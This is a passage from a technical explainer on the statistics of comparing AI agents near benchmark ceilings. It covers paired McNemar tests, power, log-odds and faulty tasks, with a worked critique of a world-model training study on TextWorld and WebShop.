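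The standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. For Qiu's templates, ρ was about 0.74. The 200 TextWorld games probably all share one house layout. If they consisted of 20 quest patterns with ten variants each, and the variants were as alike as Qiu's, the 200 games would provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. The interval for a perfect score would then start at 87%.

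That may be too pessimistic. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same repository. GPT-5's results can't be used to estimate this correlation for TextWorld, because an agent has to fail some games to show whether its failures cluster.

### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is usually more sensitive than a comparison of their overall scores. Huang and colleagues' test of planning on WebShop is a good example because the scores were far from the ceiling.

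At each step, GPT-4o proposed five actions. A world model predicted what the shop would show after each one, and GPT-4o chose the action with the most promising result. This took seven model calls per step and raised the success rate on 200 tasks from 19% to 26.5%.

| | Solved without planning | Failed without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with planning | 22 | 31 |
| Failed with planning | 16 | 131 |

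The two versions had the same result on 153 tasks, so those tasks don't help to tell the versions apart. The other 47 are discordant tasks, which one version solved and the other failed. The planning version solved 31 of these, and the other version solved 16.

The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant tasks. If planning made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be solved only with planning or only without it. The p-value is the probability that 47 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 31 to 16, in either direction. It is 0.040, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

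Huang and colleagues report 0.041, which matches an approximation that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) also uses. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two discordant counts, and the p-value comes from a chi-square table. Here the statistic is 14² / 47 = 4.17. With this many discordant tasks, the two methods almost agree.

Comparing 38 successes with 53 as if they came from separate sets of tasks gives a p-value of about 0.07. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty, without any extra runs.

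The planning result is still fairly fragile. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. In a paired test at the 0.05 threshold, the smallest difference that reaches 80% power is roughly 2.8 × √(d / n), where d is the share of discordant tasks and n is the number of tasks. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual routing benchmark, uses 3.42 instead of 2.8 because its threshold is 0.01. With 47 discordant tasks out of 200, the smallest difference at the 0.05 threshold is 9.6 points, which is larger than the observed gain of 7.5. If planning's true gain is 7.5 points, a repeat with 200 new tasks would reach p < 0.05 only about 60% of the time.

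The test also doesn't show which world model is better for planning. The 26.5% came from a world model trained with the team's new method, and an earlier world model gave 26.0%, a difference of one task. For Qwen3-8B, the new one gave 25.5% and the earlier one 24.0%, a difference of three tasks. A three-task lead can't be significant, because even the most favorable split, three wins and no losses, gives p = 0.25.

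Planning itself helped Qwen3-8B more clearly, with 34 tasks won and 14 lost (p = 0.006). That is a net gain of 20 tasks, although the reported rise in success rate from 14.5% to 25.5% corresponds to 22. The evidence for a gain is strong with either figure.

### When one agent wins every game

The same test has much less usable data on TextWorld. If one agent wins every game, the only discordant games are those the other agent loses. If the weaker agent loses k games, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^k.

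| Failures in 200 games | Success rate | p-value against a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 98.0% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 0.063 |
| 6 | 97.0% | 0.031 |

The weaker agent has to fail at least six games before the difference is significant. So in Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-5's 100% is distinguishable from Qwen3-32B's 97.0% but not from GPT-4o's 99.5%. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o aren't distinguishable either. The discordant games split five to none (p = 0.063) if Qwen3-32B also failed the one game that GPT-4o lost, and six to one (p = 0.125) if it won that game.

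If the old method fails fewer than six games, even an agent that wins every game cannot show a statistically significant improvement. A team can check for this before running the new method.

The exact test matters here because the chi-square formula without the −1 correction gives p = 0.046 for four failures and 0.025 for five, which would make both significant. Some researchers set a minimum number of disagreements for reporting a p-value. For instance, *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) gives none when two models disagree on fewer than five questions. Under the exact test, even five disagreements can't produce a significant result at the 0.05 threshold.

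An agent has to fail at least six games to be distinguishable from a perfect one, whether the test has 200 games or 2,000. Six failures is a score of 97% on 200 games and 99.7% on 2,000. When planning a test, however, researchers have to allow for chance, because an agent that fails six games on average will often fail fewer. An agent with a true success rate of 97% has only a 56% chance of failing at least six of 200 games. For 80% power, the expected number of failures has to be about eight, which means a true rate of 96% with 200 games. Telling an agent with a true rate of 99.5% from a perfect one would take about 1,600 games.

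A non-significant result doesn't show that two agents are equal. GPT-4o's true success rate on such games could be 97.5%, or one failure in every 40, and it could easily have scored higher than that in this sample by chance.

Two models with nearly equal scores can also disagree on far more questions when those scores are well below the ceiling. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists two models that disagreed on 241 questions of Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. One model was right on 121 of them and the other on 120, so their scores were almost identical. Two agents that each win 99% of the same 200 games can disagree on at most four, because each loses only two.

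### Why real gains look small near 100%

A gap of a fixed number of points is easier to detect near 100% than near 50%, because scores near the ceiling vary less by chance. At a success rate of s, the variance of a single result is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and only about 0.02 at 98%. An unpaired test with 80% power needs about 9,800 tasks per agent to tell 50% from 52%, but fewer than 800 to tell 97% from 99%.

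The difficulty is that the same improvement in ability usually produces a smaller gap near the ceiling, because there is less headroom.

One way to put improvements at different levels on a common scale is to use log-odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so an agent that wins 98% of its games has odds of 98 to 2, or 49. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

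log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 98% has log-odds of about 3.9. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The table shows how this increase changes different starting scores, and how many tasks each agent would need for an unpaired test to detect it with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold.

| Score before | Score after a gain of 0.5 | Gap in points | Tasks needed per agent |
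|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 | about 340 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | about 250 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | about 460 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | about 860 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 | about 4,100 |
| 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 | about 16,000 |

As success rates rise from 50% to 98%, the gap between the agents shrinks by a factor of almost 16. The lower variance partly offsets this, but the test still has to be about 16 times as large to detect the gap.

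A paired comparison needs fewer tasks. In the best case, the improved agent wins every game the old one won, plus some more. Since about eight new wins are enough for 80% power, the test would need around 65 games at a starting score of 50% and 1,000 at 98%. The ratio between these two numbers is about the same as before. Larger tests seem to stay useful for longer in practice. Across the 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, those with more test items tended to be less saturated.

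Treating equal steps in log-odds as equal gains in ability is a modelling choice that can't be verified from the scores, though it has a long history in educational testing. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models through item response theory, which places a model's ability and a question's difficulty on one log-odds scale. The mixed models that NIST describes also estimate an underlying ability, and NIST notes that they need more assumptions than simple averages.

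Those assumptions may fail on TextWorld. An agent at 98% might have a 2% chance of losing any game, or it might win nearly all games easily and always lose the few that contain, say, two similar keys. In the second case, a small improvement in how it reads object names could raise its score to 100%, while a large improvement in exploration wouldn't change its score. The log-odds calculation shows that a substantial gain can raise the score by less than one point, but it isn't evidence that an agent has made such a gain.

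The log-odds scale also has no finite value for a perfect score, because the odds of success would be infinite. GPT-5's interval of 98.1% to 100% therefore corresponds to log-odds of about 4 or more, with no upper limit. So even if the scale is right, these games can't measure how far GPT-5's ability exceeds what they require.

### How a few faulty tasks can outweigh the gap

If 1% of a benchmark's tasks (two in a 200-task test) are impossible because of a mistake in the task or its grading, this hardly matters when comparing agents that succeed on 19% and 39% of tasks. Near the ceiling, however, that one percentage point is larger than the 0.8-point gap between agents that succeed on 98% and 98.8%.

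If both agents fail the faulty tasks, their scores fall to about 97.0% and 97.8%. The gap is almost unchanged, but the improvement looks smaller relative to the remaining failures. On the log-odds scale, a gain of 0.5 appears as 0.31. If the starting score were 50%, the same two tasks would reduce an apparent gain of 0.5 only to 0.49.

A fault that affects only one agent is worse because it can reverse the ranking. For example, the program connecting the agent to the game could mishandle one model's way of writing commands. If the better agent loses 1% of its tasks this way, it scores 97.8% and ranks below the weaker agent, which scores 98%.

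The paired test doesn't protect against false failures. It drops tasks that both agents fail, but a false failure by only one agent counts as much as a real one. If an agent has four real failures in 200 games and a fault adds two more, the p-value against a perfect agent falls from 0.125 to 0.031, which makes the difference significant at the 0.05 level.

GPT-5 won all 200 games in the TextWorld tests by Huang and colleagues, so unwinnable games can't explain the losses in those tests. Other benchmarks have had faulty tasks, though. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected working solutions. Of the 60 benchmarks covered in the paper, 40 had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous items and unstable test setups.

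### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Running each agent several times on the same tasks provides more data, but how much this helps depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

Some of it comes from the agent, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, since another 200 might have been easier or harder. If each agent attempts every task K times and the researcher averages the results, the variance of its score, as Miller describes it, is

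(V + R / K) / n

where V measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and R is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More runs shrink only the R term. More tasks shrink both.

In Miller's example, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

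Miller also calculates the effect on a paired test with 198 tasks, close to the 200 that Huang and colleagues used. He reports that going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, he gives the variance of the difference between the two agents as 1/9, while his assumptions imply 1/12. Correcting this gives 12.9 and 6.8 points, so ten times the computing roughly halves the detectable difference.

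Real models may benefit more than this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between attempts was usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with single answers needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing reduces that gap to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, mostly in maths and programming, so the gain on WebShop could differ.

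Near the ceiling, the benefit of repeated runs depends on whether the agent loses the same games each time. If an agent that wins 98% of 200 games loses different ones in each run, ten runs give a much better estimate of its average success rate on those games than one run does. If it always loses the same four, the later runs add nothing. The ten runs then produce 40 failures from only four games, so counting all 2,000 attempts as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

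Repeating the test also doesn't spread out compressed scores or fix faulty tasks. An agent that wins 98.8% of its games still leads one that wins 98% by only 0.8 percentage points, and no agent can complete an impossible task, however many times the test is run.

Researchers sometimes set the temperature to 0 to remove variation between attempts, as Huang and colleagues did. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving one task and a 40% chance of solving another. At temperature 0, it may always solve the first and always fail the second, so the variation between attempts becomes variation between tasks, which more runs can't reduce. In the even-spread example, the part of the variance that averaging over runs can't remove triples. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At temperature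 0.8, most of the variation came from repeated attempts, and at 0.2 most of it came from the questions, while the total stayed about the same.

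## A worked case: comparing two training methods when one benchmark is near its ceiling

Huang and colleagues ran their agents on TextWorld and WebShop to compare two ways of training a world model. Their paper is a good worked case because the comparison has plenty of headroom in some settings and none in others.

Researchers can test agents in a world model that imitates the environment well, and an agent can use one to try out an irreversible action before taking it. Li and colleagues let WebShop agents simulate a purchase before clicking "buy now" and continue shopping if the world model predicted a failure. With up to ten checks per episode, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 64%. These uses fail if the simulated shop differs from the real one in ways that change what the agent does.

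### Testing a world model by replay

Both teams test a world model in three steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks in the real environment.
2. It attempts the same tasks inside the world model, which writes every response that the environment would normally give.
3. The researchers take the actions from step 2 and run them in the real environment, in the same order.

If the replay succeeds, the simulated responses led the agent to actions that really work.

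Li and colleagues summarise the result with a consistency ratio, the success rate on replay divided by the success rate in step 1. This ratio can hide failures, because the successes may be on different tasks. In one WebShop comparison by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 38 tasks in the real shop and 44 on replay, for a ratio of 1.16, but it solved only 31 tasks in both.

Huang and colleagues therefore use a pairwise consistency ratio as their main measure. They take the tasks that the agent solved in the real environment and calculate the share that the replay also solves. In the example above, the ratio is 31/38, or 0.82.

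Both ratios depend on how well the agent did in step 1. Li and colleagues found a consistency ratio of 0.56 for GPT-4o on WebShop with their Qwen-based world model (29.4% in the real shop and 16.5% on replay). Huang and colleagues tested the same published world model and found a ratio of 0.92 (19% and 17.5%). The replay rates are almost the same, so the world model looks much better in the later paper mainly because GPT-4o did worse in the real shop.

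### What each method trains the world model to do

The baseline is supervised next-state prediction. Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's episodes, 40,000 on TextWorld and 70,000 on WebShop. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the environment's next response, given the interaction so far and the agent's latest action.

The Qwen-based version exactly reproduced 70.6% of TextWorld responses and 79.1% of WebShop responses, but its average consistency ratio was 0.92 on TextWorld and 0.67 on WebShop. Exact match is a poor guide to consistency because a TextWorld room can be described in many equally good ways, while a single wrong product in a list of WebShop search results may change where the agent goes next.

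Huang and colleagues start from these baseline models and train them further with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. For each recorded step, the world model writes five candidate responses. A separate language model, called the reference agent, then calculates how likely it would be to take GPT-4o's recorded next action after reading each candidate, and after reading the real response. The reward is

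R = −|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|

where ℓ_pred and ℓ_real are the average log-probabilities per token of that action, given the predicted and the real response. The reward is highest, at zero, when the prediction leaves the action exactly as likely as the real text does. Huang and colleagues call this the behaviour consistency reward. The reference agent is Qwen3-8B, and its weights stay fixed.

They tested the idea by damaging 100 real observations in different ways. Deleting the item needed for the next action gave a word-overlap score of 0.961, while deleting something irrelevant gave 0.803, so the harmful edit scored higher. On the behaviour measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the harmful edit scored 0.100 and the irrelevant one scored 0.763.

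### Results by agent

The table gives the pairwise consistency ratio under the baseline and then under the new method. The task counts are calculated from the ratios and the agents' real success rates.

| World model | Agent | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | Qwen3-8B | 0.678 → 0.730 (118 → 127 of 174) | 0.345 → 0.483 (10 → 14 of 29) |
| Qwen-based | Qwen3-32B | 0.500 → 0.536 (97 → 104 of 194) | 0.455 → 0.485 (15 → 16 of 33) |
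| Qwen-based | GPT-4o | 0.990 → 0.990 (197 → 197 of 199) | 0.760 → 0.840 (29 → 32 of 38) |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5 | 1.000 → 1.000 (200 → 200 of 200) | 0.730 → 0.740 (57 → 58 of 78) |
| Llama-based | Qwen3-8B | 0.563 → 0.621 (98 → 108 of 174) | 0.345 → 0.345 (10 → 10 of 29) |
| Llama-based | Qwen3-32B | 0.634 → 0.706 (123 → 137 of 194) | 0.485 → 0.515 (16 → 17 of 33) |
| Llama-based | GPT-4o | 0.945 → 0.990 (188 → 197 of 199) | 0.710 → 0.890 (27 → 34 of 38) |
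| Llama-based | GPT-5 | 0.935 → 0.990 (187 → 198 of 200) | 0.690 → 0.720 (54 → 56 of 78) |

With the Qwen-based world model on TextWorld, the baseline already preserves 197 of GPT-4o's 199 wins and all 200 of GPT-5's. Even a perfect method could have added only two wins for GPT-4o and none for GPT-5, so we can't tell from these two rows whether the new reward is better.

WebShop has the opposite problem. The rise from 0.345 to 0.483 for Qwen3-8B is one of the largest in the table, but it comes from a difference of four tasks out of 29. Even if the new world model succeeded on all ten tasks where the baseline did, plus four more, the exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

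The number of cases is small because the pairwise ratio only counts tasks that the agent solved in the real environment. WebShop leaves room for improvement, but Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of 200 requests, so one task moves its ratio by 3.4 percentage points. TextWorld has many more cases, and one game moves GPT-5's ratio by only half a point, but the strongest agents have no room to improve with this world model. For 80% power, a paired test needs about eight tasks gained and none lost, which means about 58 solved tasks if the true gain is 0.138. At Qwen3-8B's success rate, that would take about 400 requests, and more if the new method also lost some tasks.

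WebShop episodes inside the world models also tend to run out of steps. For four of the Qwen3 agents, between 82% and 97% of episodes reached the 50-step limit, compared with none in the real shop. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the world model failing to reproduce the signal that a purchase is complete, and to agents getting stuck in loops when the simulated pages grow long. Li and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch they saw on WebShop to the search results. When they gave the world model real search results to start from, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

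As a check, Huang and colleagues recalculated the WebShop ratios using only tasks whose simulated episode ended before the limit. The new method was still best or tied for best in every row. But for Qwen3-8B with the Qwen-based world model, the ratios of 0.714 and 0.824 are consistent with 10 of 14 tasks and 14 of 17. The check therefore uses even fewer tasks than the original result, and it no longer compares the two methods on the same set of tasks.

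The most convincing single rows are on TextWorld with the Llama-based world model. The baseline loses 11 of GPT-4o's 199 wins, and the new method loses two. We don't know how many of these losses are on the same games, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The paired test gives p = 0.004 if both of the new method's losses are also among the baseline's, and p = 0.02 if neither is. For GPT-5, with 13 losses against two, the range is 0.001 to 0.007. The same agents and games can therefore show a difference between the methods when the baseline is weak enough to leave headroom.

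Huang and colleagues describe the gains as clearest on WebShop. The average change in the ratio is larger there, at about 0.062 compared with 0.040 on TextWorld. In task counts, however, the gain is larger on TextWorld, which accounts for 60 of the 79 additional successes that the new method preserves over the baseline across the whole table.

Some of the gain could come from additional training, since the new method continues training from the finished baseline. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the baseline models the same extra training, but with a reward for word overlap. On WebShop with the Qwen-based model, the word-overlap version preserved 110 of the four agents' 178 successes, against 111 for the baseline and 120 for the behaviour reward. Extra training alone therefore doesn't seem to help there. It does sometimes help on TextWorld, where the word-overlap version of the Llama-based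 model preserved 198 of GPT-5's 200 wins, the same number as the behaviour reward.

### Thirteen wins, three ties and no losses

Huang and colleagues' main statistical argument is that nearly all the results favor the new method, not that each row is significant by itself. Two benchmarks, two base models and four agents make 16 cells, and the new method beats the baseline in 13, ties in three and loses in none. A sign test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.0002 for 13 to 0.

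This leaves out the ties. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advises against this because ties support the hypothesis that the methods are equal. He splits them evenly between the methods and ignores one if their number is odd. That changes the result to 14 to 1 (p = 0.001).

Two of the three ties are the TextWorld cells in which the baseline scored 0.990 and 1.000. The new method had almost no chance to win those cells, so dropping them is reasonable. The third tie is Qwen3-8B on WebShop with the Llama-based world model, where both methods succeeded on 10 of 29 tasks. The new method had room to improve on the other 19 tasks but made no net gain, which counts against it. Whether ties are counted or dropped makes little difference to the conclusion.

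A more serious problem is that the sign test assumes independent cells, as Demšar also points out. The 16 cells contain only 400 different tasks, because all four agents and both base models use the same 200 tasks on each benchmark. The cells also contain only four world models trained with the new reward, each used in four cells. If one of those models turned out well by chance, all four of its cells would probably improve.

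The total number of preserved tasks rises for all four trained world models, so counting each model once gives four wins out of four. A sign test then gives p = 0.125. This is too high because the test ignores the size of the gains, but the published p-value of 0.0002 is far too low.

The other two tests in the paper have the same weakness. One resamples the 16 cells and gives an average gain of 0.051, with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.077. That interval is calculated as if the cells were independent, which they are not. The other test ranks four training methods within each cell and compares their average ranks. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows another problem with comparing average ranks. In a comparison of seven classification programs on 54 data sets, whether two programs differed significantly could depend on which others were included.

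None of these tests accounts for random variation between training runs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each model only once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that if the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of five percentage points, a researcher needs 16 runs of each method to establish a five-point gain and about 99 to establish a two-point gain. The average gain here is 5.1 points. World models may vary less between runs than the models in that guide, but one run of each is not enough to tell.

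In *Why2Speak* (2026), three training runs with the same reward produced effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of the model's behaviour. The differences between these runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

### Whether the gains favour the reference agent's relatives

The reference agent is Qwen3-8B, and two of the four evaluated agents are Qwen3 models. The reward might therefore train the world model to preserve whatever Qwen models respond to, which would inflate the results for Qwen agents.

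With the Qwen-based world model, the average gain is 0.064 for the two Qwen agents and 0.023 for the two GPT agents. Huang and colleagues point out that the GPT average includes the two TextWorld cells at the ceiling. When they leave those out, the average GPT gain rises to 0.045, and the gap between the Qwen and GPT agents appears to shrink from about 0.041 to 0.019.

But this adjustment removes TextWorld only from the GPT average. The Qwen average still includes it, and the gains there were smaller. Using WebShop alone for both groups gives averages of 0.084 for the Qwen agents and 0.045 for the GPT agents, a gap of 0.039, which is almost the same as the original gap. Removing near-ceiling results from a comparison is sensible, but the same benchmark has to be removed from both groups.

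But the corrected gap is weak evidence of favouritism because it is based on five extra tasks for the Qwen agents and four for the GPT agents.

Huang and colleagues have a better argument in the results from the Llama-based world model. There the reference agent, the world model and the GPT agents come from three different families, and no cell starts quite so close to the ceiling. The GPT agents gain 0.078 on average and the Qwen agents 0.040, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. Much of the GPT lead comes from one cell, GPT-4o on WebShop, where the count rises from 27 to 34 of 38. Without that cell, the GPT average is about 0.043 and the two families gain about equally, which still counts against a general advantage for Qwen agents.

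Huang and colleagues also retrained the Qwen-based WebShop model with other reference agents. The table shows how many of each agent's real successes were still successes when replayed.

| Agent | Baseline | Reference: Qwen3-8B | Reference: Ministral-3-8B | Reference: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (of 29) | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (of 33) | 15 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (of 38) | 29 | 32 | 29 | 29 |
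| GPT-5 (of 78) | 57 | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| Total (of 178) | 111 | 120 | 119 | 112 |

Qwen3-8B gained most when it was its own reference agent, and hardly at all otherwise. As a reference agent, Ministral-3-8B produced almost the same total gain as Qwen3-8B and helped Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 more. Llama 3.1 8B added one task. The paper correctly says that the alternative reference agents match or beat the baseline in all eight comparisons, but five of the eight are ties in task counts. With one training run per column, the differences between reference agents could easily be luck.

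### Saturated for agents, but not for world models

Whether a set of games is saturated depends on what the researcher wants to compare. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash won every TextWorld game, both in the real games and inside their Qwen-based world model. When they replayed the actions from the world model in the real games, only 76.3% ended in a win. With the Llama-based world model, the figure was 93.1%.

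These games can't rank the strongest agents, but they separate the two world models by 17 points for this agent. With the Qwen-based model, the seven agents' replay rates range from 69.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 100%, although their real success rates are within 2.6 points of each other. In a similar case from the later paper, Qwen3-32B won 194 of 200 real games, but the replay preserved only 97 of those wins under the baseline.

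Li and colleagues think world models do worse with some agents because all the training episodes came from GPT-4o, so an agent that behaves differently takes the world model into situations it has not learned. They tested this in SciWorld, a text game set in a science laboratory. Replacing GPT-4o's episodes with a mixture from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

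Huang and colleagues illustrate how a simulated game can go wrong, using a quest that ends with putting a lettuce on a stove. Qwen3-8B's first seven commands were the same in the real game and in both Llama-based world models. In the baseline world model, the agent then walked south to the living room, and the world model rejected its attempt to return north. Later, looking around the living room produced a description of the bedroom. The agent wandered until the step limit. In the world model trained with the behaviour reward, the agent tried to "rest" the lettuce on the stove, got the same kind of error message that the real game gives, and won with its next command.

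A world model can also be too easy. Qwen3-0.6B lost all 200 real TextWorld games, but it won 85 of them (42.5%) inside the Qwen-based baseline. With the behaviour reward, these false successes fell to 19 (9.5%). For Qwen3-1.7B, they fell from 69 to 34.

| Agent (200 games each) | Wins in the real games | Wins in the baseline world model | Wins in the model trained with the behaviour reward |
|---|---|---|---|
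| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 85 | 19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 | 75 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 174 | 200 | 194 |
| Qwen3-32B | 194 | 200 | 199 |
| GPT-5 | 200 | 200 | 199 |

The drop from 85 false successes to 19 is the strongest evidence in the paper for the new reward. It is far too large to come from the choice of tasks, and luck could explain it only if training were unusually variable. The drop also matters in practice, because someone who tested agents only in the baseline world model would rank the 0.6-billion-parameter model above the 1.7-billion one and think that both won more than a third of their games. The world model trained with the new reward ranks the two correctly, though it still overrates them.

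A perfect agent would not have revealed this problem, because an agent that always wins can't have a false success. GPT-5's row is nearly identical under both methods. These TextWorld games are therefore a good test of whether a world model is too lenient if the test includes agents that lose, even though the games are useless for comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.

Simulated people can be too lenient as well. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants. Many of the simulators were so polite and forgiving that they made the agent's task easier. Huang and colleagues recommend replaying the agent's actions in the real environment before relying on any score from a world model. This takes little extra work for TextWorld and WebShop, whose real environments are programs anyone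 can run, but it is harder when the agent's task involves interacting with a person.

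## What to do when scores are near the ceiling

A researcher whose agents win nearly every game can examine the existing runs more closely, generate harder games or move to another benchmark. Examining the saved records takes an afternoon. Moving to another benchmark requires setting up a new environment and running every agent again.

### Getting more from the same runs

The simplest change is to count failures instead of successes. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B lost six of 200 TextWorld games and GPT-4o lost one, which is easier to grasp than success rates of 97.0% and 99.5%. But counting failures adds no information and leaves the p-value unchanged, so describing the five-game difference as "83% fewer failures" would overstate it.

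Counting the commands an agent needs to win adds information, because every game that both agents win then contributes to the comparison. Games that either agent lost should be left out, since a lost game has no finishing time. The count measures how directly an agent reaches the goal, which is different from whether it succeeds, and a shorter route isn't always better. For example, reinforcement learning roughly halved the length of the first WebShop agent's episodes but made the agent worse at choosing sizes and colours.

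Token use can also separate agents with similar scores. *TALES* lists how many tokens (word fragments) each model used on its TextWorld games. OpenAI's o1 earned 97.8% of the available points and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku earned 94.9%, but Haiku used about two and a half times as many tokens. Some of that difference may come from the same failures that lowered Haiku's score, because an agent that is stuck can keep playing until the step limit.

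Token counts and prices can also rank models in opposite orders, so a paper on efficiency should report both. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents in four simulated shops. Its Qwen 3.6 Plus agent used 64% more input tokens per task than its GPT-5.4 agent, partly because Qwen splits the same page into more tokens, but it cost $0.09 per task, compared with $0.40 for GPT-5.4.

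Subgoal points mainly help to compare agents that often lose. An agent that wins every game normally collects every point as well, so the points add little when scores are near the ceiling.

Each added measure also increases the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If two agents are equally good and a researcher compares them on five independent measures, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a difference at the 0.05 level. So it's best to name the second measure, and the question it will be used to answer, before looking at the results.

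### What task-by-task results reveal

Publishing the outcome of every task takes very little effort, and it lets other teams run paired comparisons without repeating the experiment. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentBoard* page lists these outcomes for 13 older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 867 tasks from nine environments, including WebShop. The results form a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each task, and each cell records whether the model completed the task. About 5% of the cells are empty.

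No model bought a French vanilla soy wax candle for under $50 or a pair of long-lasting Wrangler jeans for under $70. These two requests lower every model's score but don't help to rank the models. One model bought water-resistant brown trousers for under $40, and a third of the models found a short-sleeved top in size xx-large for a teenage girl.

The percentages for the request for a top are consistent with four of 12 models succeeding. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and this request separates 32 of them (4 × 8). A request that only one of the 12 solves separates 11 pairs. A request that all 12 solve separates none, as with the request for the candle. A set of TextWorld games that every agent wins consists entirely of such tasks. Removing tasks that every agent solves would change the percentages but not the number of tasks by which one agent leads another.

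Tasks that every agent fails may be faulty, or they may become useful later if better agents can solve them. We can't tell which from the matrix.

One success can also be luck. The model that bought the brown trousers was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which ranks only fifth of the 13 overall.

### Making the games harder

A researcher can make TextWorld harder by generating longer quests in bigger houses and by withholding the instructions and the list of admissible commands. The games are free, so the main drawbacks are having to run the agents again and being unable to compare the new scores directly with older ones. Two collections of games for language models, *BALROG* and *TALES*, show how much these changes separate agents' scores again.

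*BALROG* uses three TextWorld tasks, including Coin Collector. It runs each model between 5 and 25 times per task, with a different random seed each time, and scores the share of subtasks completed. The prompt explains the available types of action, and the agent sees only its 16 most recent observations. In late 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on TextWorld, but agents playing Coin Collector often returned to rooms they had already searched and missed other areas entirely. The short history may partly explain this, because after 16 moves the agent can no longer see its observations of the first rooms.

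*TALES* uses ten cooking games, one for each difficulty level. Level 1 has one room and one ingredient and takes seven moves, while level 10 has 12 rooms and three ingredients and takes 44. The agent has 100 steps and gets no list of commands, only a suggestion to type "help" when stuck. The table shows the average percentage of points that some of the models earned in early 2025, not their success rates.

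| Model | Levels 1–8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (one run) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 78.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9 | 78.2 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 41.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

The harder settings helped distinguish models of GPT-4o's strength. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is 27 points here, compared with 1.4 on the easy games used by Li and colleagues. GPT-4o lost points even on level 1, perhaps because it had to work out the wording of commands.

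Nine of the ten games don't help distinguish the top four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 97.3 over all ten games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 95.5. The 1.8-point difference comes entirely from an 18-point difference on level 10, averaged over the ten games.

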